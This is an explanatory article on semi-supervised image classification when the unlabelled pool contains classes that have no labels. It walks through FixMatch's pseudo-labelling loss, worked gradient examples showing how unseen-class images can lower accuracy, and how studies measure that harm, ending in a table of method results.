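# Semi-supervised learning when the unlabelled data contains unseen classes

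## Semi-supervised learning and the assumption that every class has labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled ones. It suits tasks where examples are easy to collect but hard to label. For instance, a hospital may store thousands of scans that only a specialist can interpret. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a probability for every class on a fixed list.

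A developer is training a classifier for six kinds of animal: bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. The developer has labelled a few dozen photographs of each kind and used a web crawler to fetch a hundred thousand more by searching for animal words. These hundred thousand form the *unlabelled pool*, the examples without labels that are used in training alongside the labelled set. Many show the six animals, but others show foxes, or a truck with a horse painted on its side. The six kinds are *seen classes*, meaning that each has at least one labelled example. A class with no labelled examples, such as fox or truck, is an *unseen class*, whether or not the pool contains pictures of it.

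A common experiment has almost the same form. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. In *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept the labels of 400 images from each animal class and drew 20,000 unlabelled images from all ten classes, so the vehicles were the unseen classes.

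### The labelled-only baseline

Whether the unlabelled pool is worth using depends on how much it improves on the *labelled-only baseline*, which is the same model trained only on the labelled set. When the pool is clean, the improvement can be very large. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trained on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, 25 for each of the ten classes. Their labelled-only baseline misclassified 39.12% of the test images, and the same network trained with the pool misclassified 5.07%. With 4,000 labels, the error rates were 12.74% and 4.26%, a smaller gap, as expected, because the model had less left to learn from the pool.

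A poorly tuned baseline inflates such gains. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) gave the baseline and each semi-supervised method 1,000 tuning trials each. An earlier paper had reported that one method reduced the baseline's error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. With equal tuning, the method reduced it from 20.26% to 16.37%. Oliver and colleagues also pretrained a network on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, then retrained it on the 4,000 labelled images alone. Its error was 12.09%, slightly lower than the 13.13% of the best semi-supervised method in their comparison. A pretrained network is therefore worth including in the comparison when a developer can use one.

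### How a model learns from examples without labels

Most deep semi-supervised methods add a second term to the usual training loss. Chen, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning*, write the general objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_l \sum_{(x,y)\in D_l} L_{\text{sup}}(x,y,\theta)\ +\ \lambda_u \sum_{x\in D_u} L_{\text{unsup}}(x,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network, $D_l$ for the labelled set of pairs of an image $x$ and its class $y$, and $D_u$ for the unlabelled pool. The labelled loss $L_{\text{sup}}$ is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The unlabelled loss $L_{\text{unsup}}$ cannot use the true class. The weights $\lambda_l$ and $\lambda_u$ set the balance between the two terms, and setting $\lambda_u = 0$ gives the labelled-only baseline. Many methods start with a small $\lambda_u$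 and raise it during training.

Two ideas supply most of the unlabelled losses in use. *Consistency regularisation* penalises different predictions for two altered versions of one example. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone mirrors it or shifts it a little to the left, so the predictions for the two versions should agree. In symbols,

$$L_{\text{unsup}}(x,\theta) = d\big(p(y\mid x;\theta),\ p(y\mid \hat{x};\theta)\big),$$

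where $p(y\mid x;\theta)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network returns for $x$, $\hat{x}$ is an altered version of $x$, and $d$ is a measure of the distance between two such lists, for example their mean squared difference. This loss does not require the network to settle on a class. Two predictions of "half dog, half cat" agree perfectly.

The other idea, pseudo-labelling, does require it. A *pseudo-label* is a class that the model assigns to an unlabelled example and then trains on. Usually, the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label only if its probability exceeds a threshold. How well this works depends on how often the pseudo-labels are correct, because they enter the loss exactly as human labels do.

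### FixMatch, step by step

FixMatch, introduced by Sohn and colleagues, combines the two ideas, and its loss remains the usual starting point. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (Yuan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) still builds on a loss of the same form, which it presents as the common base framework.

FixMatch trains the network in small batches, each with $B$ labelled images $x_b$, their labels $p_b$, and $\mu B$ unlabelled images $u_b$. Here $b$ numbers the images and $\mu$ is the ratio of unlabelled to labelled ones. A label $p_b$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The network's class probabilities for an image $x$ are $p_{\mathrm{m}}(y\mid x)$. The weak alteration $\alpha$ mirrors an image half of the time and shifts it by up to 12.5%. The strong alteration $\mathcal{A}$ applies randomly chosen distortions, such as changes to colour or geometry, and then blanks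 out a patch. The cross-entropy $H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$ measures how badly the probabilities $q$ fit the target $p$.

1. The labelled images give the labelled loss after a weak alteration:
$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\ p_{\mathrm{m}}(y\mid \alpha(x_b))\big).$$
2. The network predicts class probabilities for a weakly altered version of each unlabelled image, $q_b = p_{\mathrm{m}}(y\mid \alpha(u_b))$.
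3. If the largest of these probabilities, $\max(q_b)$, lies below the threshold $\tau$, the image adds nothing to the loss in this batch.
4. Otherwise the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label, $\hat{q}_b = \arg\max(q_b)$.
5. The network predicts again, this time for a strongly altered version of the same image, and the loss compares that prediction with the pseudo-label:
$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\ H\big(\hat{q}_b,\ p_{\mathrm{m}}(y\mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big),$$
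where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not.
6. An update of the parameters reduces the sum $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$.

Sohn and colleagues used $\tau = 0.95$, $\lambda_u = 1$, $B = 64$ and $\mu = 7$ on all their datasets except ImageNet, so each batch had 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. For ImageNet they lowered the threshold $\tau$ to 0.7 and raised the weight $\lambda_u$ to 10.

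Suppose that a weakly altered photograph from the pool gets a probability of 0.97 for "dog". This is above the 0.95 threshold, so "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. If the strongly altered version gets only 0.60 for "dog", the photograph's loss is $-\ln 0.60$, or about 0.51, and the update pushes the 0.60 upwards. If the first prediction had been 0.80, the photograph would have added nothing to the loss, though it might pass the threshold in a later batch. The divisor $\mu B$ counts every unlabelled image, including those that don't pass. Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training, so the unlabelled term starts small and grows without any schedule for $\lambda_u$.

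The difference between the two alterations matters a great deal. When Sohn and colleagues used the weak alteration in step 5 as well, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. The threshold matters less. With 250 labels and $\tau = 0.95$, 98.13% of the unlabelled images cleared the threshold at the end of training, and 3.47% of those had a wrong pseudo-label. With $\tau = 0.25$, every image cleared it, 6.39% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, and the test error rose from 4.84% to 6.40%. A high threshold gives more accurate pseudo-labels but slightly fewer of them. That tradeoff was favourable on a pool where every image belonged to one of the ten labelled classes and so had a correct pseudo-label available.

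### The shared-class assumption

FixMatch, like most methods of its kind, assumes that every example in the pool belongs to a seen class. This assumption is built into the formulas, since the six probabilities in $q_b$ add up to one and $\arg\max$ always returns one of the six animals. A photograph of a fox therefore has no correct pseudo-label. If the network returns 0.97 for "dog", the photograph passes the threshold and step 5 trains the network to classify it as a dog. Raising $\tau$ may exclude some foxes, but it does not give the network an output for "none of the six", because $\max(q_b)$ only measures how far one seen class leads the other five.

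He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, use distributions to describe how the assumption fails. The labelled examples come from a distribution $P(x,y)$ of images and classes. Part of the unlabelled pool comes from the matching distribution of images, $P(x)$, and the rest comes from a second distribution, $Q(x)$, whose classes do not overlap with those of $P$. The *mismatch ratio* is the share of the pool that comes from these unseen classes. Semi-supervised learning whose unlabelled pool includes unseen classes is called *open-set semi-supervised learning*. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) describes such a pool as uncurated, which fits because the problem starts with how people collect the data.

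Guo and colleagues (2020) gave several examples of how unseen classes get into unlabelled data. When developers crawl the web by keyword to train a web page classifier, the crawl returns many categories that the labelled pages lack. Unlabelled medical images often contain lesions from conditions other than those the model is meant to diagnose. Photographs gathered by keyword from social networks cover broader concepts than the labelled ones do. Developers will find the problem hard to avoid. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* that unlabelled data take little labour to collect because nobody checks them, and checking each one by hand would use up the labour that the method was meant to save.

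The mismatch ratio can range from near zero to nearly 100%. Oliver and colleagues describe a developer who wants to tell ten particular people apart, has a few photographs of each, and adds a large collection of random faces, almost none of which belong to the ten. The animal crawl is a milder case. So is STL-10, a benchmark with 5,000 labelled images in ten classes and 100,000 unlabelled images, some of which fall outside the distribution of the labelled set. On STL-10 with 1,000 labels, Sohn and colleagues got an error of 7.98% with FixMatch, compared with 20.66% for the labelled-only baseline. A pool that breaks the assumption can therefore still improve a classifier, and He and colleagues found conditions in which the unseen-class images themselves helped.

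Three related problems call for different methods. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, usually starts from an accurate classifier or plenty of clean data, and a developer with a few dozen labels and an unsorted pool has neither. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo, 2022) lists a change in the appearance of the same classes as covariate shift. For example, the labelled images may be photographs of dogs and the pool may contain cartoon dogs, but every image still has a correct label among the seen classes. In open-world semi-supervised learning, the classifier must sort the unseen classes into new categories, whereas the animal classifier does not need to group the foxes.

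### Two harms, and the meaning of "safe"

Unseen classes can do harm in two ways, the first of which is to lower accuracy on the seen classes. Training on foxes with the pseudo-label "dog" may make the network worse at recognising dogs, and Oliver and colleagues showed in 2018 that adding a mismatched unlabelled pool can leave accuracy lower than using no unlabelled data at all. The developer can detect this harm by comparing the classifier with its labelled-only baseline on an ordinary test set of the six animals.

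The second harm occurs when someone gives the finished classifier a photograph of a fox. In the standard set-up, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the model recognises only the six known classes, so it has to label the fox as one of them, and it may do so with high probability. A classifier trained only on the labelled data has this weakness too. Training on the unlabelled pool can make it worse, because each fox image that clears the threshold pushes the network towards a confident "dog". Yuan and colleagues report that methods that filter the pool by these probabilities still make overconfident errors on images of unseen classes.

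The ordinary test set does not measure the second harm. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of the six animals, and one in ten of the photographs users submit shows something else. At most 81% of its answers are then correct, while its *closed-set accuracy*, the accuracy on test examples of the seen classes only, is still 90%. The extra errors matter more in some uses than in others. A wrong caption on a holiday photograph is a nuisance, but a confident diagnosis of a disease the patient does not have can lead to the wrong treatment.

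In this literature, *safe semi-supervised learning* normally means learning that does no worse than the labelled-only baseline. Guo and colleagues defined it this way in 2020, and *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, treats safety as the same guarantee. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) documents several mathematical versions of this aim, all of which compare the result with what the labels alone would have given. In their study of a number of safe methods, He and colleagues measure accuracy on a test set that contains only seen classes. Safety in this sense concerns the first harm, so an animal classifier can be safe and still label every fox a dog.

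Some recent work uses "safe" more broadly. *CaliMatch* (2025) describes its method as safe semi-supervised learning, and its evaluation also covers the detection of unseen classes and calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Those measurements are relevant to the second harm. A developer comparing two methods described as safe should therefore check whether the test images included any unseen classes.

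## How unseen-class examples harm a classifier during training

### One fox through a FixMatch update

Reduce the animal classifier to three seen classes, dog, cat and horse, and take one photograph of a fox from the unlabelled pool. The last layer of the network returns a raw score, or *logit*, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

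Suppose the network returns these values for the two altered versions of the fox.

| | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, weak version | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probabilities, weak version | 0.954 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Pseudo-label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits, strong version | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probabilities, strong version | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Gradient on the strong version's logits | −0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

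The weak version's top probability, 0.954, just exceeds the usual threshold of 0.95, so "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. The last row is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. For cross-entropy after a softmax, it equals the probabilities minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - \hat{q} = (0.63,\ 0.23,\ 0.14) - (1,\ 0,\ 0) = (-0.37,\ 0.23,\ 0.14).$$

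An update moves against the gradient, so it raises the dog logit and lowers the other two. A photograph of a real dog with the same logits would produce the same gradient.

Repeated updates make the classifier more confident in its error. If every update moved the logits by the full size of the gradient, the strong version's probability for "dog" would rise from 0.63 to 0.75, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 over five updates. Real updates change the network's parameters and usually move the logits less, but in the same direction. The two versions of the fox share those parameters, so the weak version's probability of 0.954 tends to rise too, which keeps the fox above the threshold. Other foxes that started at 0.90 may also rise above it.

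The same update also reaches photographs of seen classes. Let $h$ be the list of features that the last layer receives for the fox, and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$, so that $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. The gradient on $w_k$ is $(p_k - \hat{q}_k)\,h$. After a step of size $\eta$, a different photograph with features $h'$ has its logits changed by

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(p_k - \hat{q}_k)\,(h \cdot h').$$

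If the features of a cat photograph overlap with the fox's, the photograph's dog logit rises by $0.37\,\eta\,(h\cdot h')$ and its cat logit falls by $0.23\,\eta\,(h\cdot h')$, which moves it towards "dog" by $0.60\,\eta\,(h\cdot h')$ in total. The calculation leaves out the changes in earlier layers, but it shows how a wrong label on a fox can reduce accuracy on cats.

### Wrong pseudo-labels gather in one class

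Experiments have shown this mechanism in plain pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels the pool, trains on the result and repeats. In *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) split CIFAR-10 into seen animals and unseen vehicles, as Guo and colleagues had. A model trained only on the labelled data spread its pseudo-labels evenly across the animal classes for animal images, but unevenly for vehicle images. When the researchers then ran pseudo-labelling on a pool of only vehicles, the final model assigned almost all vehicle test images to a single animal class, along with many images of the other five animals.

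One explanation is that the labelled set cannot correct wrong pseudo-labels on examples from unseen classes. When a cat gets the pseudo-label "dog", training on the labelled cats counteracts the error. No labelled photograph shows a vehicle, so nothing counteracts the pseudo-labels given to vehicles, and the class the network favours gains more examples with each round.

The concentration of wrong labels in certain classes causes only part of the damage. In another test, Han and colleagues assigned each unseen class to a different seen class, which spread the wrong labels evenly. Even with the best of ten such assignments, accuracy was lower than when the unseen-class images were left out. It fell from 76.21% to 75.99% on CIFAR-10, and from 58.68% to 50.52% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes. Labelling unseen-class images as seen classes therefore seems to be of no use,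 even when the labels are consistent and evenly spread.

Raising the confidence threshold gives only limited protection. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis on Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, call a threshold safe if the correct pseudo-labels above it outnumber the wrong ones. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels. Adding 10,000 scene photographs from LSUN to the unlabelled pool moved the safe threshold closer to 1, where fewer correct pseudo-labels remain. Most of the pseudo-labels on the LSUN images went to two classes, the same two that the model already favoured on CIFAR-10 images.

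In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a similar concentration in FixMatch. They averaged the class probabilities over the unlabelled images in a batch and measured how far the average lay from an even split, with zero meaning perfectly even. The value was 0.143 with a clean CIFAR-10 pool and 0.552 when half of the pool came from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The average includes predictions for the house-number images, so it shows which classes those predictions favoured but is little evidence of damage to the seen classes. Overconfidence remains a design problem, and in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) added a training mechanism specifically to limit it in pseudo-labels.

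### Entropy minimisation

Some methods penalise uncertain predictions directly. They add the entropy of the prediction to the loss,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. For the fox's strong version, the gradient of this entropy on the logits is about (−0.28, 0.13, 0.15). It pushes towards "dog", just as the pseudo-label did. The difference is that an entropy loss without a threshold acts on every image, so a fox with only 0.45 for "dog" also moves towards it if "dog" is in the lead.

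Park, Yun and colleagues (2021) say in *OpenCoS* that wrongly guessed labels harm the classifier through entropy minimisation and consistency regularisation. They do not isolate the effect of either, so this explanation is a proposal. It has indirect support, since training on the most probable class also drives predictions towards certainty, as entropy minimisation does, and Luo and colleagues describe the two techniques as closely related.

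Luo and colleagues also give some reason to suspect that forcing the classifier to choose a class does more harm than training it to predict consistently. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, adding LSUN images lowered the accuracy of plain pseudo-labelling from 72.14% to 67.04%. The accuracy of a consistency method rose from 88.29% to 88.60% with one set of image alterations but fell from 88.87% to 86.42% with another, so the choice of alterations evidently matters too. A consistency loss can be low even when the prediction for an unseen-class image is undecided, which may be why these images sometimes do no harm.

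### Enforced class balance

Several methods adjust their predictions so that the average over the pool matches an expected class balance. ReMixMatch, a predecessor of FixMatch, does this through *distribution alignment*. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that class's expected frequency to its average predicted probability on the pool, then rescales the results to add up to one. The expected frequencies usually come from the labelled set.

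Suppose the three animals should be equally common, but the foxes have raised the average prediction to 0.6 for dog, against 0.2 each for cat and horse. Alignment then multiplies every dog probability by 0.56 and the other two by 1.67. A real dog's probabilities of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) become (0.33, 0.42, 0.25), so its most probable class is now "cat".

The adjustment can also help. It lowers the fox's weak prediction from 0.954 to 0.87, so a method that also applies the 0.95 threshold would ignore the fox. Which effect is larger depends on the pool and the rest of the method.

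The evidence does not show whether enforcing class balance adds to the harm from unseen-class examples. Park and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and filled 80% of the unlabelled pool with images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. ReMixMatch, which enforces balance, reached 28.51% accuracy, FixMatch reached 35.99%, and the same pretrained network trained on the labels alone reached 54.26%. This order is consistent with enforced balance adding to the harm. However, ReMixMatch differs from FixMatch in other ways too, and it did better than FixMatch, 47.61% to 34.94%, when the seen classes were CIFAR-10's six animal classes and the unseen ones were its four vehicle classes. Harm from enforced balance is arithmetically plausible, but it still needs to be tested by running the same method with and without that step.

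### Batch statistics

An unseen-class image can affect training even if no loss term uses it. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation*, which standardises each feature over the current batch:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take a feature whose average is 0 on the seen classes and 4 on the unseen ones, with variance 1 in each group. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the case analysed in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the mean is 2 and the variance 5. A seen-class image with a value of 1 would have stayed at 1 in a clean batch. Here it becomes −0.45. The network also keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for use after training, so the distortion can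 carry over to the finished classifier.

In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of batch normalisation on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, using a three-layer network and a consistency method. Without batch normalisation, unseen-class points far from the boundary between the crescents barely moved it. With batch normalisation, unseen-class points moved the boundary a lot wherever they lay. Freezing the running averages while unlabelled points passed through the network reduced the effect, but the network still did worse than the one without batch normalisation.

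The evidence from photographs is weaker. Park and colleagues gave the images they detected as unseen-class their own normalisation layers. With CIFAR-10 as the seen classes, SVHN as the unseen classes and four labels per class, accuracy rose from 55.25% to 56.70%, a gain about as large as the spread between runs. Sharing normalisation layers with unseen-class examples does harm classifiers on toy data, but the effect may be minor in image classifiers.

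### Fewer places for seen-class images

At a mismatch ratio of 0.5, about 224 of the 448 unlabelled images in a FixMatch batch belong to unseen classes. Even if the threshold excluded all of them, the seen-class images' contribution to the unlabelled loss would have half its usual weight, because the divisor $\mu B$ stays the same. Each seen-class image would also appear half as often in a fixed number of updates. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Chen, Fu and colleagues, each of the 50,000 seen-class images would appear about 459 times with a clean pool and about 229 times if 50,000 unseen-class images were added.

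No study has isolated the harm done by unseen-class examples from the effect of training on fewer seen-class examples. He et al. partly separated the two by keeping the seen-class images fixed while adding unseen-class ones. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 36.5%, compared with 61.7% for a baseline trained only on the labelled data. The fall cannot be due to a smaller supply of seen-class images, since that was held fixed, but it might be due to their smaller share of each batch. A direct test would enlarge the batch to keep the number of seen-class images per update the same.

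A comparison in *C-Score* suggests that the places taken up by unseen-class examples are not the main cause of FixMatch's loss of accuracy. With 40 labels, its accuracy was 71.34% with a clean pool, 70.51% when half of the pool came from SVHN, and 62.53% when half came from CIFAR-100. Results varied by several points between runs, so small differences mean little. But SVHN and CIFAR-100 took up the same number of places, so lost places can hardly explain a fall of nine points with CIFAR-100 alone. FlexMatch, a variant that adapts the threshold to each class, lost about ten points with SVHN, so the conclusion may not extend beyond FixMatch.

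In the same runs, CIFAR-100 images passed FixMatch's threshold at only about 2% of the rate of seen-class images at the end of training. Wrong pseudo-labels on unseen classes were therefore scarce by then, which makes it harder to attribute the damage to them, though they may have been more common earlier. Some of the damage could come from seen-class images that the network labels wrongly.

### Which updates oppose the labelled examples

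That possibility is central to Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*. They compared the directions of different gradients across the network's parameters. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they are exactly opposed. When the network takes a small step of size $\eta$ along an unlabelled gradient $g_u$, the labelled loss changes by approximately

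$$\Delta L_{\text{sup}} \approx -\eta\, (g_s \cdot g_u),$$

where $g_s$ is the labelled gradient. An opposed update raises the labelled loss, and an orthogonal one leaves it roughly unchanged.

The paper measures against an "oracle supervised direction", a term it does not formally define. In machine learning, an oracle is a source of information that a real training run would lack, so the term probably means the direction training would take if the true labels were available. Experimenters can compute this direction on a benchmark because they have the labels and have only hidden them, but a developer with a real unlabelled pool has no such labels to use.

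Gradients from unseen-class images were mostly close to orthogonal to this direction. Chen, Shao and colleagues liken them to random noise, which can still weaken the learning signal in large quantities. *Hard seen-class examples* are images of seen classes that the model gets wrong or is unsure about. The misclassified ones often produced gradients that opposed this direction.

The three-class example shows why that might happen. Suppose the fox were an odd-looking cat with the same logits. The pseudo-label "dog" would give a gradient of (−0.37, 0.23, 0.14) on the logits, while the true label would give (0.63, −0.77, 0.14). The cosine between these gradients is −0.85, so the update is nearly opposite to the one the true label would produce. The same comparison can't be made for the fox, because none of the three outputs is correct.

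This measurement deserves caution because the paper presents it as a density plot, without naming the dataset or giving figures. Near-orthogonality is also expected by default, since two random directions in a space with a million dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *C-Score* also compares the labelled and unlabelled gradients of each batch, but only in the final layer. For FixMatch, the cosine between them was 0.000 with a clean pool and averaged within 0.001 of zero with every kind of unseen-class image. A value near zero therefore does not distinguish a harmful pool from a useful one, at least in that layer. With only 40 labels, the network probably fits the labelled images almost perfectly late in training, which would make the labelled gradient too small to have a meaningful direction.

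Orthogonality also concerns only the seen classes. An update that makes the network more certain that a fox is a dog may not change the labelled loss, because no labelled image shows a fox.

### When rejecting examples causes harm

If misclassified seen-class examples do the most damage, removing the unseen classes cannot solve the whole problem. A perfect filter would discard every fox but keep an odd-looking cat with the pseudo-label "dog". Real filters also tend to reject images that the model classifies with low confidence, including unusual cats and dogs whose pseudo-labels are correct. The network then trains on the easy photographs and learns little from them. Chen, Shao and colleagues call this feature starvation. Methods that put images suspected of belonging to unseen classes into an extra "unknown" class carry a related risk, because a cat placed in that class trains the network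 to lower its probability for "cat".

They also tested a crude form of rejection, which discards a batch's whole unlabelled gradient whenever it opposes the labelled one. They added it to two open-set methods, IOMatch and the method of *Diversify and Conquer*, on four benchmarks each. Closed-set accuracy fell in five of the eight comparisons, by up to 4.15 points, and rose by less than one point in the other three. Their own remedy, which removes only the opposing part of the gradient, did better in all eight. Because the test discards whole batches, it provides little evidence about filters that assess images one by one, but it does suggest that a conflicting update can contain something useful. A developer should therefore count both the seen-class images that a filter discards and the unseen-class images that it lets through.

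### Similar and distant unseen classes

Unseen classes that resemble seen ones can do more damage in two ways. First, they are more likely to get a confident prediction and so receive a pseudo-label. Using features learned without labels, Park and colleagues found that a gazelle scored about 78% for "deer", while a pizza scored about 10% for each of the ten classes. Second, the overlap $h\cdot h'$ from the worked update is larger. Training on gazelles as deer changes the scores of real deer and horses more than training on pizzas would, because gazelles share more features with them. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained on a toy problem without batch normalisation, only unseen-class points near the decision boundary moved it much.

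Unseen classes can harm training even when they are very different from the known classes. They can shift the batch statistics further than similar classes do, and a network may make confident predictions on images that look meaningless to a person. In tests by Luo and colleagues, even random noise lowered the accuracy of plain pseudo-labelling from 72.14% to 69.09%.

Gazelles' resemblance to deer can harm a classifier, but it could also help. Gazelle photographs could teach a network about hooves, horns and fur, which help to tell deer from dogs and which a few dozen labelled photographs may not show well. Han and colleagues suggest that learning to separate aeroplanes from trucks could similarly help a network separate birds from dogs, because wings matter in both cases. When they trained with the true labels of the vehicles, accuracy on the six animal classes rose from 76.21% to 79.25%.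 Real unlabelled data lacks those labels, so a method would have to learn the features another way.

The same unlabelled pool can contain some examples that help training and others that harm it. *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides unlabelled examples into friendly and unfriendly ones, according to how far their gradients are from the average gradient of the loss. The paper's theory assumes this division, and an experiment on Tiny ImageNet is consistent with it. With 120 seen classes and 50 labels for each, training with the whole pool gave higher accuracy than training on the labelled examples alone, and training with a selected part of the pool gave the highest accuracy of the three. Knowing the mechanisms is not enough to predict whether a given pool will help or harm, so a developer has to test it.

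## Measuring the harm

### The 2018 test

Researchers usually look for the first harm, lower accuracy on the seen classes, by changing the mismatch ratio and watching the test error. Oliver and colleagues did this in 2018 with the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, using 400 labels per class and an unlabelled pool drawn from four classes at a time. The mismatch ratio was the share of those four classes that were vehicles rather than animals, so a ratio of 25% meant one vehicle class. They varied it from zero to 100%, ran each setting five times, and compared the results with a baseline trained on only the 2,400 labelled images.

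Some methods had a higher error than the baseline. Oliver and colleagues concluded that a developer may do better to pay for more labels than to collect unlabelled images with little relation to the task. They published these results only as curves, without numerical values. They also kept the settings they had tuned on clean pools, and acknowledged that new tuning might narrow the gap. The test therefore showed that harm can occur, but it gives little idea of how large the harm would be for a method tuned for a pool with unseen classes. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) reuses their six animal classes, with the same 400 labels each.

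### Replacing images or adding them

The 2018 test kept the pool the same size, so every unseen-class image replaced a seen-class one. In a pool of 20,000 photographs, for example, all of them show seen classes at a mismatch ratio of zero, but only 8,000 do at 0.6. If accuracy is lower at 0.6, the 12,000 unseen-class images may have harmed training, or the classifier may have missed the 12,000 seen-class images they replaced. He and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 against earlier evaluations, including the accuracy curves that Guo and colleagues had published for their own method. Each step of the 2018 test also removed every unlabelled image of one animal, which changed the balance among the seen classes.

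Removing seen-class images from the unlabelled pool can lower accuracy a lot. In one experiment, He and colleagues kept the number of unseen-class images fixed and varied the number of seen-class ones. FixMatch's accuracy was 41.9% with no seen-class images in the pool, 54.8% with a fifth of the available ones, and 60.3% with all of them. In a replacement design, some of that difference would be counted as damage from unseen classes.

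The objection doesn't refute the 2018 result, however. If the unseen-class images were harmless, a shortage of seen-class images would move a method's performance towards the labelled-only baseline, but not below it. Something other than the shortage must therefore explain a result below the baseline. The cause could still be the method itself, if it would also do worse than the baseline on a clean pool. The 2025 results contain several such cases, so the comparison needs to include a clean pool.

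He and colleagues instead used an addition design, which keeps the seen-class images fixed and adds unseen-class ones. On CIFAR-10, they took the first five classes (aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) as seen and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) as unseen. They used 100 labels, 20 per class, and averaged the results of three runs. Their variable $r$ is not the mismatch ratio but the share of the 25,000 available unseen-class images that they added to the pool.

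Converting one into the other requires the number of seen-class images. The study's public code, *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model* by the GitHub user rundohe, sets this to a fifth of those available, or about 5,000. The published accuracies fit that value. If it is right, two of the study's experiments share a setting, and in that setting the two accuracies reported for each method agree to within 0.2 points for 14 of the 15 methods. With about 5,000 seen-class images, the conversion is as follows.

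| $r$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen-class images | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Mismatch ratio | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% |

The main experiments raise the share of unseen classes in the unlabelled pool from zero to half in the first step, so they include no measurements for a developer whose crawl contains 10% or 30% unseen classes.

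The two designs suit different decisions. A developer choosing between two equally large sources of photographs faces a replacement problem, because the source with more foxes has fewer dogs. A developer deciding whether to remove the foxes from an existing crawl faces an addition problem. He and colleagues accept that a fixed pool size is closer to how people collect data, since people rarely know the mismatch ratio beforehand. Their own design still lets the seen-class share of each batch shrink, to about one in six at $r=1.0$.

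### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The baseline, trained only on labelled data, reached 61.7% on CIFAR-10. The table gives closed-set accuracy for six of the 15 methods tested. Three are FixMatch and two variants with adaptive thresholds, FlexMatch and FreeMatch. The other three, OpenMatch, MTCF and UASD, come from research on unseen classes. The table splits the overall effect into a "clean gain", which is the accuracy with the clean pool minus the baseline, and a "loss", which is the drop in accuracy when all the unseen-class images were then added.

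| Method | Clean pool, $r=0$ | Full pool, $r=1.0$ | Clean gain | Loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% | −0.5 | 24.7 | −25.2 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 44.0% | +14.3 | 32.0 | −17.7 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 47.3% | +9.6 | 24.0 | −14.4 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 63.8% | +15.3 | 13.2 | +2.1 |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 69.2% | +15.5 | 8.0 | +7.5 |
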